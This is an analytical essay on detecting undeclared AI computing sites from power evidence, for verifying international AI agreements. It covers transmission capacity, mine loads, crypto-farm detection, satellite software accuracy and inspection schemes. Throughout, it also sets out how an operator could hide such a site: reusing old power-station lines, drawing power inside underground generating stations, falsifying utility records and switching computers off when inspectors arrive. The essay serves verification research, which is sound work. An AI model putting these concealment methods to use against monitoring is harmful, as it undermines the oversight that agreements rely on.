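Spare line capacity at a mine is weak evidence of a hidden computing site, because mines expand. ElectraNet says the South Australian line has "significant additional capacity" for future connections. Even at an assumed 800 amps, one 275 kV circuit can carry about 380 MVA, more than three times what the two mines need. S&P Global reports plans to increase Carrapateena's ore production from 4.5 million tonnes a year to 7 million, and eventually to 12 million. At 31 kWh per tonne, the full expansion would raise the mine's average load from about 16 MW to 42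 MW.

Lines can also serve more customers than an observer realizes. The Prominent Hill mine used to get its power through BHP's line to the Olympic Dam mine. Mining Weekly's *New power line to keep OZ Minerals connected* (2018) explains that BHP told Prominent Hill's owner in 2017 that it would stop sharing the line, and that the agreement was due to end in August 2020. Before then, anyone who measured the flow near the grid end of the line and attributed it all to Olympic Dam would have overestimated that mine's load.

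A smelter can make a mine resemble a data center from above. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The Kamoa-Kakula copper mine has a large power supply and 178 MW of backup generators. It also has a 60 MW uninterruptible power supply that can run for up to two hours, according to Engineering News' *Copper smelter advances to steady state operations* (2026). Deep, hot mines may also have refrigeration plants, with cooling towers or fans on the surface. An analyst who saw this equipment outside a portal would need to know whether the mine had a smelter before drawing conclusions from it.

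### Checking the stated need against the ore

The calculation above relies on the mine's own figure of 45 MW. An operator with something to hide could exaggerate what the mine needs, so an analyst should compare the figure with how much ore it processes:

average load = tonnes per year × kWh per tonne ÷ 8,760 hours

Published figures for mines are only a rough benchmark. IFC's *Oyu Tolgoi LLC* gives a design rate of 100,000 tonnes of ore a day, mostly from an open pit. At 130 MW, that is about 31 kWh per tonne. Engineering News' *Kamoa-Kakula Copper Complex, Democratic Republic of Congo* gives a design capacity of 14.2 million tonnes a year. At 208 MW, that mine would use about 128 kWh per tonne, roughly four times as much.

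The two benchmarks give 28 MW and 117 MW for the imaginary mine. The higher estimate would exceed the capacity of both transformers, while the lower would leave 17 MW of the stated need unexplained. Kamoa-Kakula's figure is higher partly because the complex has a smelter, although the smelter received its first concentrate only in late December 2025. The mines may also have produced less ore than the design allows, which would raise the true figure further.

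An estimate that adds up each use of power is more reliable because the analyst can check its parts. The one above also gives 28 MW, though the depth, water flow and ore hardness are assumptions. An error of up to 30% either way would put the mine's real need at 20 to 37 MW and leave about 8 to 25 MW of the stated 45 MW unexplained. Using 28 MW instead of 45 MW also raises the limits on a hidden load, from 12 to 29 MW within firm capacity and from 69 to 86 MW without a reserve.

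The unexplained power could have an ordinary cause, such as unusually hard rock or a need for refrigeration. An inspector could ask to see the refrigeration plant, pumps and mill motors, and compare their nameplate ratings with the mine's records. An analyst without access to the site could only say that the stated need looked high.

The operator might exaggerate the ore production as well. Most copper ore ends up as tailings, the wet waste that leaves the mill, which the mine usually pumps into a large pond. Eight million tonnes of tailings a year would fill about 5.5 million cubic meters and raise the surface of a two-square-kilometer pond by nearly 3 meters, enough to measure with repeated satellite surveys. Some mines put part of their tailings back into the tunnels, so a slower rise doesn't prove that the mill processed less ore.

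This test works better for aluminum, because smelters use a large and fairly consistent amount of electricity for each tonne of metal. A smelter that diverted 150 MW of a 960 MW supply to hidden computers would produce about 94,000 fewer tonnes a year, a shortfall of 16%. Someone who could estimate production from shipments, and knew the plant's energy use per tonne to within 5%, would have a fair chance of noticing the shortfall.

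### How utilities have found hidden cryptocurrency farms

Governments and utilities have much more experience searching for hidden cryptocurrency farms than for hidden AI sites. A bitcoin farm runs machines that repeat a simple calculation for a chance to earn new coins. Each modern machine draws around 3.5 kilowatts all day, and electricity is the main running cost, so some operators steal it by bypassing the meter.

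A utility can detect this by comparing the energy that enters a neighborhood with the total on its customers' meters. Suppose a local transformer supplies an average of 500 kilowatts and the meters account for 430. If the wires normally lose 25 kilowatts, 45 kilowatts are missing, enough for about 13 machines. The CIA used the same kind of subtraction for the Urals, but the local transformer serves only a few hundred customers, so the missing power is a much larger share of the total.

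In November 2025 Malaysia's energy ministry told parliament that illegal miners had cost the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion) since 2020. The utility had found them at 13,827 premises. At an assumed half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that money would pay for an average load of about 180 MW, slightly more than one large computing site uses. This is about 13 kW per premises, or somewhat more if each farm ran for only part of the period. The utility could find these farms because it owned the wires and knew how much electricity nearby customers should be using.

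In June 2019 Iran's energy ministry blamed cryptocurrency mining for an unusual 7% rise in national electricity use. Authorities then seized about 1,000 machines, which had been drawing roughly 1 MW, from two former factories. On a grid that carries tens of gigawatts, 7% is thousands of megawatts, so the national figure could not have led anyone to those two buildings. By 2021 the government thought 85% of mining in the country was unlicensed, and the state power company was offering rewards to informants.

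Police can also find a cryptocurrency farm while looking for something else. In May 2021 officers in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit that they suspected was a cannabis farm. They had noticed frequent visitors, wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 bitcoin machines running on stolen electricity. The heat was good evidence of a hidden electrical load, but police were wrong about what the load was for.

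These methods would help less with a government's own computing site. The utility could meter the site properly and keep the readings secret, so there would be no missing power to find. A foreign analyst would not have meter readings like those Tenaga Nasional uses. We also can't tell from the Malaysian and Iranian figures what share of hidden farms the authorities found, and a farm that paid its bills under another business's name would be less likely to appear in them.

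Large farms in the open are easier to monitor. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a thermal satellite image of a bitcoin site at Rockdale, with 3.5-meter pixels. SatVu, which sells the images, says they show which cooling units and substations are carrying a load. A large transformer would fill only a few pixels, but its oil could be more than 10°C warmer at half load than when idle, and at night sunlight would not interfere. The article doesn't compare the image with metered loads, so it is better evidence that SatVu can tell active equipment from idle than that it can estimate megawatts.

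### From bitcoin to AI at Lake Mariner

Bitcoin machines can't train AI models, because their chips are built for a single calculation, but the power supply that serves them can also run AI hardware. TeraWulf built Lake Mariner at a former coal power station of about 700 MW, and the company's *Our Sites* says the campus uses the station's transmission connections. The lines that used to carry the station's output now supply the campus. An operator who put a hidden site near a closed power station could also reuse its lines, and analysts would have no new line to find.

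In September 2025 the site had 245 MW of bitcoin capacity and 22.5 MW for AI and similar computing. A year later, TeraWulf (2026) reported 102 MW of computing equipment in its leased AI buildings, with another 336 MW under construction. Bitcoin revenue fell by 69% over the same period, according to The Block's *TeraWulf's bitcoin mining revenue falls 69% as HPC leasing surges* (2026). Revenue also depends on the price of bitcoin, so bitcoin's share of the power didn't necessarily fall by 69%. TeraWulf (2026) had blamed an earlier drop on lower production and a lower price.

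A TeraWulf filing describes leases that give the tenants access to as much as 750 MW, which the company can divide between its bitcoin and AI subsidiaries through different subleases. An analyst who identified the whole supply from overhead images would still not know how much of it went to AI.

At Lake Mariner the change of use was easy to see because the company put up new buildings. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) dates the first land clearing to October 2024, and the first large AI building was operating a year later. Satellite images from March 2026 showed 17 cooling units on the roof of a building still under construction. Bitcoin machines can often run in simple sheds with fans and no backup generators, while AI servers need better cooling and a much faster network. An operator could make these changes out of sight inside a mountain, except for deliveries and any additional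 cooling.

The same power can support very different amounts of AI computing. A 245 MW bitcoin farm provides none. If the owner replaced its machines with the hardware in the site's first two AI buildings, 245 MW of total power could support about 220,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the site's newer buildings, which probably use Google's chips, to achieve about 2,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, twice the rate at Abilene. With those chips, 150 MW of computing equipment would be equivalent to about 360,000 H100s.

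Even at a site with published figures, it can be hard to tell when the computers are running. TeraWulf expected the second AI building to be complete in March 2026, and Epoch AI counts it as operational from the end of that month. But Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* (2026) notes that a drone video from May 8 showed none of the cooling fans moving, which suggests the building was not in use. Someone who relied on the company's schedule could have dated the start of operations at least five weeks too early.

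### Gas, diesel and nuclear power on site

An operator who generates power inside the mountain doesn't need a transmission line. Epoch AI finds that data centers with their own generation almost always connect to the grid as well, but their owners want cheap, reliable power. Someone hiding a site might accept higher costs and more interruptions.

Gas turbines like those at Colossus could get their fuel through a buried pipe. A 150 MW plant that turned 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity would burn about a million cubic meters of natural gas a day. At 50 atmospheres, a pipe 20 cm across could carry that much with the gas moving at less than 8 meters a second. Laying the pipe would leave a trench like that of a buried cable, and there would be a valve station where the pipe branched off the main pipeline. The pipeline company's records could show the gas leaving the main.

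The exhaust would be much harder to conceal. Such turbines might release about 400 kg of gas a second at 500°C, or nearly 900 cubic meters. Venting it at 20 meters a second would require openings totaling about 45 square meters. The operator could mix the exhaust with cooler air, but keeping the mixture within 30°C of the outside temperature would take more than 7,000 cubic meters of air a second.

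On-site generation also adds to the heat that has to leave the mountain. A 150 MW site with a grid connection has to remove about 150 MW of heat. If the site runs its own gas turbines instead, nearly all the energy in the fuel eventually becomes heat, for a total of about 430 MW. An analyst looking for heat would therefore be more likely to find the site than if it used a buried cable.

Diesel generators have the same problem and need conspicuous fuel deliveries, about 30 tankers a day for 150 MW. A mine offers partial cover because its trucks and generators use diesel anyway. African Review's *Ivanhoe Mines gives DRC power projects update* reports that Kamoa-Kakula had secured five months' supply in case of disruption. Large fuel tanks at a mine are therefore not suspicious in themselves. The number of tankers arriving over several weeks would be better evidence, especially if the mine had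 no power cuts.

A nuclear reactor would not need a pipeline or frequent fuel deliveries. Naval reactors are one possibility, and Scher and Thiergart count at least 100 American ones. They think a government could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts of power for AI training, though not easily. The Soviet Union ran far larger reactors inside a mountain at Zheleznogorsk, so it is possible to excavate enough space for one.

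A reactor produces no exhaust gas, but it turns only about a third of its heat into electricity. To supply 150 MW at 30% efficiency, it would have to produce 500 MW of heat, nearly all of which would have to leave the site. If the cooling water warmed by 10°C, the site would need about 12 cubic meters of it a second, compared with 3.6 for the same computers on a grid connection. It would have to be near a river, a large lake or the sea, which would narrow an analyst's search. The operator would also have to obtain the reactor and its fuel without attracting attention, and few countries build reactors of this type.

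### A load beside underground generators

An underground hydropower station already has most of what a hidden computing site needs. The transformers may be in a cavern, as at Dinorwig, and the access tunnel is wide enough for heavy equipment. An operator could excavate another hall nearby and connect it directly to the generators. Its power would not pass through the station's export lines, and the lines and switchyard outside would look the same as before.

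The water still has to pass through the turbines. A station's electrical output is

P = ρ × g × Q × H × efficiency

where ρ is the density of water, g is the acceleration due to gravity, Q is the flow in cubic meters a second and H is the height through which the water falls. With a flow of 100 cubic meters a second, a fall of 500 meters and an efficiency of 90%, the output is

1,000 × 9.81 × 100 × 500 × 0.9 = 441 MW

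If only 291 MW left on the transmission lines, the remaining 150 MW would have gone somewhere inside the station. Its own pumps, lights and fans should need no more than a few megawatts.

An observer could estimate the flow from a gauge in the river below the station, or from how quickly the reservoir fell when little water was coming in. Magnetic sensors near the lines could measure the exported power. With errors of 5% in the flow and 3% in the efficiency, the estimate of generation would be off by about 26 MW. A 10% error in the exported power would be 29 MW. If these errors are independent, the difference between generation and exported power would be off by about 39 MW, which is small enough to clearly detect a 150 MW load but not a 10 MW one.

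The method works less well at larger stations. At a station generating 1,728 MW, Dinorwig's maximum output, the same percentage errors would come to nearly 190 MW, more than the whole load of a 150 MW site. An inspector could do much better with access to the generators' meters. The operator might still blame the missing energy on worn turbines or a leaking tunnel, but at the smaller station those losses would have to account for a third of the output.

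The water could also hide the heat. If all 100 cubic meters a second absorbed the heat from a 150 MW site, the water would warm by less than 0.4°C, which would be hard to distinguish from natural changes in the river's temperature. The site would not need cooling towers or a separate outlet.

If low water stopped the turbines during a dry month, the computers would need power from the grid, which would arrive through the lines that normally carried the station's output. A sensor that detected the direction of power flow would then show 150 MW entering a power station that should have been using almost none. To avoid this, the operator could switch off the computers or keep one turbine running. With a drop of 500 meters, that turbine would use about 34 cubic meters of water a second, which an observer could still measure downstream.

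## Searching a whole country for an undeclared load

In most of the cases so far, an analyst already had a site to examine, such as a tunnel entrance or a mine. Someone checking that a country has no undeclared computing sites would instead have to map its power lines and substations, match them to known customers and look for equipment that supplies nothing they can identify.

Checking a whole country's substations by hand would be slow. *A Reproducible Method for Mapping Electricity Transmission Infrastructure* (2024), which combines OpenStreetMap with data on American transmission lines, works from about 60,000 substations. One person looking at each for ten minutes would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the work.

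### How well software finds substations

Much of this research uses images from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites that pass over the same place about every five days. The images are free and cover nearly all land, but each pixel is 10 meters across, so a substation of 5,000 square meters fills only 50 pixels.

In *Improving satellite imagery segmentation using multiple Sentinel-2 revisits*, Jindgar and Lindsay (2024) trained software to mark the pixels in satellite images that show substations. They trained it on images of about 22,000 places, most of which contained a substation, and tested it on about 5,000 others. They scored it by dividing the correctly marked area by the total area that was either marked or actually substation. The best version, which combined four images from different dates, scored 0.58, compared with 0.55 for a single image. If the marked and true areas are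 the same size, a score of 0.58 means that the software marked about 73% of the true substation area. The score measures area, so it doesn't give the share of substations that the software found.

They also ran the software on 19,000 images without substations, and it wrongly marked pixels in fewer than 5% of them. Most of these false alarms covered fewer than 100 pixels. But 100 pixels is a hectare, twice the size of the 5,000-square-meter yard, so an analyst who ignored every patch that small would ignore the yard too. Each image covers about 5.2 square kilometers, so covering a country the size of Spain would take about 96,000 images. If 5% of them contained a false alarm, analysts would have about 4,800 places to check.

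Telling one kind of substation from another is harder. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image models, most of them already trained to recognize general patterns in large collections of satellite images. The test set came from 18,756 locations on all seven continents, each 600 meters across and centered on a known piece of infrastructure. The models had to identify the type of infrastructure.

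| Type of site | Best F1 score of any model |
|---|---|
| Airport | 0.853 |
| Train station | 0.821 |
| Data center | 0.776 |
| Transmission substation | 0.388 |
| Distribution substation | 0.330 |

F1 combines the share of substations the software finds with the share of its detections that are correct. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.388 for transmission substations means the software finds 39% of them and 61% of its detections are wrong. The distinction between transmission and other substations matters in a search because a 150 MW site normally needs a transmission connection, while a 10 MW site doesn't.

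Some of the errors may be in the reference labels that Guthrie and colleagues used for scoring. They took the labels from OpenStreetMap and checked a sample in Maine and New Hampshire against maps from utilities and the grid operator. Only 42% of the substations in the sample were clearly one type or the other, 24% were mixed, and 23% could not be classified even with the utilities' maps.

The software scored better on data centers, but that score is little guide to how well it would find a site inside a mountain, which has no large roof to recognize. Every image in the test also contained some kind of infrastructure, so the results don't show how often the software would mistake a farm or an ordinary factory for a data center.

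It is also unclear how well the software would work in an unfamiliar country. Guthrie and colleagues divided the world into 200 km squares and used different squares for training and testing, so a model couldn't do well by memorizing a neighborhood. But they trained on every continent and didn't test any model on a continent missing from its training data. When they cut the training data to 30%, the best model's average score fell only from 0.579 to 0.525. That suggests the software can learn from fewer examples, though the remaining examples still came from the same regions as the test.

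Sharper images make it possible to look for individual pieces of equipment. In *Comparing Object Detection Models for Electrical Substation Component Mapping*, Bansal, Mody and colleagues (2025) trained 16 programs to draw boxes around transformers, circuit breakers, reactors and alternative energy equipment. The best program scored 0.881 out of 1, with a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. Transformers were the hardest to find, with an average score of 0.347 across all 16 programs.

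Bansal and colleagues then ran a faster program, which had scored 0.623, on aerial photographs of 11,083 known American substations. Each pixel covered about 60 cm. The program found an average of 0.86 transformers per image, and none in at least half of them. Most substations have at least one transformer, so the program probably missed many. Some transformers may have been outside the picture, which was only 150 meters across. An analyst who used these counts to estimate how much power each substation could supply would often get zero.

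Software can map power lines too. *GridTracer* (2021) proposes finding the towers in high-resolution images and working out which ones are connected. Transmission towers are 10 to 100 meters tall, so they are easier to find than the poles of local lines. *Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data* (2022) notes that maps of high-voltage lines are often available, while data on medium- and low-voltage lines often aren't. An unexplained line to a 150 MW site might therefore stand out on a map, but a line to a 10 MW site could be one of thousands that nobody had mapped.

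All these programs look for equipment in the open. If the cable is underground and the transformers are inside the mountain, the main visible trace may be the compound where the cable meets an overhead line. At 30 by 80 meters, the compound would fill 24 pixels of a Sentinel-2 image, while the head house of a deep cable tunnel would fill two or three.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even much better software would produce mostly false alarms, because hidden sites are rare. Suppose that a country has 50,000 ordinary substations and five that supply hidden computing sites. A program flags 90% of the hidden ones and only 1% of the ordinary ones:

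5 × 0.90 = 4.5 true alarms

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 false alarms

Fewer than 1% of the flagged substations would supply a hidden site. For half of them to supply one, the program could wrongly flag only 4.5 ordinary substations, or about one in 11,000. None of the tests above shows accuracy close to that.

The 90% figure is also a generous assumption. To train such a program, researchers would need many examples of substations that supply hidden computing sites, and no public collection exists. They could use substations at mines or underground power stations instead, but the program might then learn to find mines rather than computing sites.

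Whether 500 false alarms are a serious problem depends on how each one has to be checked. If an analyst can rule out each one in a day with better images, the whole list would take one person a little over two years, and an intelligence agency could easily spare that person. An inspection agency that had to negotiate a visit to each place could not get through the list.

### Narrowing the list

An analyst could start with a map of known customers. A flagged substation beside a steelworks probably supplies it, and the size of the steelworks roughly indicates how much power it needs. In the United States, some utilities publish maps of their local lines, which Guthrie and colleagues used in their check. In a more secretive country, the analyst might have to identify the customers from images.

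Older images can show when a substation appeared or gained a new bay, which helps narrow the search because most ordinary substations were there long before anyone built large AI clusters. Teague and colleagues think satellites are most likely to reveal underwater sites during construction, and they warn that a cable laid before an agreement took effect might attract no attention. Archived images help with this if someone reviews them.

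A third clue would be signs of tunneling nearby, such as a portal, a heap of rock or a new road that ends at a hillside. The next table applies all three clues to the flagged substations, using invented percentages.

| Test | Hidden sites that pass | Ordinary substations that pass | Hidden sites left | Ordinary substations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5 | 50,000 |
| The software flags it | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 500 |
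| No known customer explains it | 80% | 10% | 3.6 | 50 |
| It is new or enlarged | 90% | 20% | 3.2 | 10 |
| There is tunneling nearby | 60% | 10% | 1.9 | 1 |

The final list has about three places, including two of the five hidden sites. The tests removed the other three hidden sites.

The table assumes that the tests are independent, which is too optimistic. A new mine that is missing from the map would appear as an unexplained customer with a new substation and fresh tunnels. If such mines accounted for half of the ten ordinary substations left before the last test, at least five would pass it instead of one. Fewer than a third of the places on the list would then be real computing sites.

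It would be better to rank the substations than to discard every one that fails a test. For example, a computing site that shares a mine's supply would fail the test for known customers. With the percentages in the table, about nine ordinary substations would fail only that test, which is few enough to check as well, and there would be roughly an even chance that a hidden site was among them.

### What the verification proposals expect from power evidence

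Papers on how to verify an AI agreement generally treat power as one clue among several. Scher and Thiergart cite Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) for the idea that power could reveal secret data centers, because large ones need so much electrical infrastructure. Scher and Thiergart list grid analysis and satellite images among their methods, and rate the use of satellite images as highly feasible within a year. That rating is about how soon governments could use the method, not how many hidden sites they would find.

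In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking known data centers from ruling out hidden ones. Their plan has six main layers, including security features in chips, sensors, whistleblower programs and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement, which they consider less robust. The plan's power meters would be inside data centers that inspectors already know about, to check whether the reported work accounts for all the computing.

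| Source | Size of site or cluster | What power evidence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 5,000 H100s, about 6 MW | Too small to find by its power use |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of AI chips | Check known sites with meters |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | 10,000 H100s, about 10 MW | Show a large, steady load, but not what it is for |
| Teague and colleagues | 100,000 H100s, 150–200 MW | Reveal an underwater site while ships lay its cable |

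The first two rows are the most worrying for anyone who hopes to find undeclared sites by their power connections. "Thousands of AI chips" could draw only a few megawatts, which a medium-voltage line can supply.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the search might not have to go on forever. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, inspectors would only have to find chips already hidden when it began. Of 20.2 million AI chips in data from Epoch AI, 15.7 million have a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest could be traced, leaving around a million. That is only a loose limit on what someone could hide, because at 1,450 watts per chip, the figure used earlier for an H100, a million chips would need 1.45 GW, as much as nearly ten 150 MW sites.

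### Where the 10 MW threshold comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW and may miss smaller ones. Their source is Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that identifies data centers. By their account, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

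The largest site that the program missed was 3.2 MW, and the sample contained no sites between that and 10 MW. Detection could start to fail anywhere in that range, so these results don't establish 10 MW as the threshold.

The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites behind it. When a test has no misses, the upper limit of the true miss rate is about three divided by the number of cases, with 95% confidence. If they tested 20 sites, the program could still miss up to 15% of large data centers. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 sites. They also don't give a false-alarm rate, which is needed because a program that labeled every building a data center would also find all the large ones.

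Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. Someone first has to choose which buildings to run the program on, and the base-rate problem returns if they choose every building.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis of sites that nobody was trying to hide. They also give a physical reason to expect a change around this size. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 10 MW computing site needs only about 2,000 square meters, so a row of cooling towers beside it would look odd.

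This is a good reason to expect satellites to find an ordinary 10 MW data center. It doesn't apply to a site inside a mountain, where there is no small building to compare with the cooling towers and the heat may leave in water. The clue also comes from cooling equipment rather than power equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the operator is actively hiding it. By their conversion, such a site would draw 10 to 100 MW, so hiding it raises the detection threshold by as much as a factor of ten.

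### Whether small sites would escape

The sceptical case is strongest for small sites. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide had a capacity of more than 0.1 MW, and that between 335 and 1,325 had more than 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these estimates, add that the 10 MW figure is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. An inspector looking for a small computing site would therefore have to rule out thousands of legitimate data centers, along with hospitals, cold stores and telephone exchanges that also run day and night. Heim also co-wrote the plan by Baker and colleagues that treats satellite images as a supplement.

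Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should track chips instead of searching for data centers. They think a government would accept a 30% higher cost for a training run if splitting it among 20 sites of 6 MW each let it escape detection. They also note that more than 80% of the power data centers use is for work other than AI, so a search for data centers would mostly find ones used for other work.

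One reply is that 20 sites also give the searchers 20 chances. If each has an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that someone finds at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If a single large site has a 60% chance of being discovered, splitting it up helps the operator only if each small site has less than about a 4.5% chance, which may well be achievable at 6 MW. The small sites would probably share a design, so a method that missed one would tend to miss the others, and the real chance of finding at least one would be lower than 64%. Finding one would expose only a twentieth of the computing, although its data links or purchase records might lead investigators to the rest.

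The argument is much weaker for a single site of 150 MW or more. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, though they can't rule it out. Scher and Thiergart don't entirely reject searching for data centers either, and they recommend doing both.

### What works from orbit and what needs access

Satellites can observe a country without its agreement, which is a great advantage because most evidence of how much power a site uses requires some kind of access.

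| Evidence | What the searcher needs | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No permission | New lines, substation bays and excavation | Misses buried and indoor equipment |
| Aircraft and drones | Permission to fly, or a secret flight | Details a few centimeters across, seen from the side | The country can refuse |
| Magnetic sensors | Access to land near the line | The power flowing at that moment | The line may have other customers |
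| Utility records | The utility's cooperation | The size and daily pattern of each metered load | The country can falsify them |
| Inspections | A right of entry | What the power is for | Inspectors must first know where to go |

With honest utility records, an inspector could search a list of large customers, each with a name and an address, instead of 50,000 substations. The inspector could sort the list by how steady each load was and visit the customers whose loads didn't fit their stated business. Many of those customers would still be innocent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

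A government hiding a site would have good reason to falsify the records. The easiest way would be to attribute the load to another user, such as a cement works, and leave the megawatts unchanged. An inspector could catch this by visiting the cement works, or by comparing its output with its power use.

Leaving the load out altogether would be harder, because the power also passes through other substations on its way to the site. Someone would have to alter the readings at each of them and at the power stations. Comparing these readings to find a missing load is the same subtraction the CIA tried in the Urals, but with metered figures instead of estimates.

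Inspectors could detect false readings without checking every meter. Suppose a grid has 330 main substations, about as many as England and Wales, and the government has altered the readings at four of them. Inspectors who took their own measurements at 20 substations chosen at random would have about a 22% chance of including at least one of the four. If they chose a new 20 each month, the chance would reach 95% after a year. But the government could switch off the computers whenever inspectors arrived at one of the four, so inspectors would have to come without warning or leave their instruments in place.

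Even complete and accurate grid records would leave out a site that ran entirely on its own generators. They could also fail to reveal computers hidden inside a declared data center. To detect those, Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the power the data center uses with what its declared chips should need. They warn that this is difficult if the building mixes old and new chips, or AI and ordinary servers.

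Countries may refuse this kind of access for reasons unrelated to AI. Scher and Thiergart point out that a rule covering every data center above, say, 5 MW would include some that run classified government networks. Teague and colleagues, writing about underwater sites, argue that refusing monitoring would itself be suspicious. That is reasonable, but a refusal from a country with many military secrets would be weak evidence of a hidden computing site.

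### Why Epoch AI's coverage is not a detection rate

The best public measure of how much AI computing outsiders have located comes from Epoch AI. In December 2026 it estimated that its database of large data centers covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. This does not mean that a hidden site has a 46% chance of being found.

Epoch AI mostly finds sites through news reports, permits and company announcements, then uses satellite images to work out the details. The owners of these sites weren't hiding them, and many had advertised them. Much of the other 54% is probably in smaller or older data centers that Epoch AI never tried to list, so that share doesn't represent sites that a search missed.

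The percentage also measures computing capacity, not the number of sites. Suppose a country has one 1 GW data center and ten 50 MW ones, all with the same chips. Someone who found only the largest would have covered 67% of the computing but just one site in eleven. A search for a hidden 50 MW site would therefore seem much more thorough if judged by the first number than by the second.

Koopmanschap and Barten, also using Epoch AI's data, report that the identified facilities house only 15% of the world's AI chips. Both figures could be right, because a new chip can do several times as much computing as an old one and the database concentrates on large, recent sites. Epoch AI may also have added sites between the two estimates.

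The total is also uncertain, which is why the interval is so wide. If an operator had obtained chips missing from the sales data, neither the 46% nor the 54% would include those chips.

To measure a detection rate, researchers would need a region where someone else had already listed the location of every large underground load, such as mines and hydropower stations. Analysts would search the region without seeing the list. If they found 18 out of 30 loads, the rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 42–75%. This rate would apply only to operators who weren't trying to hide.
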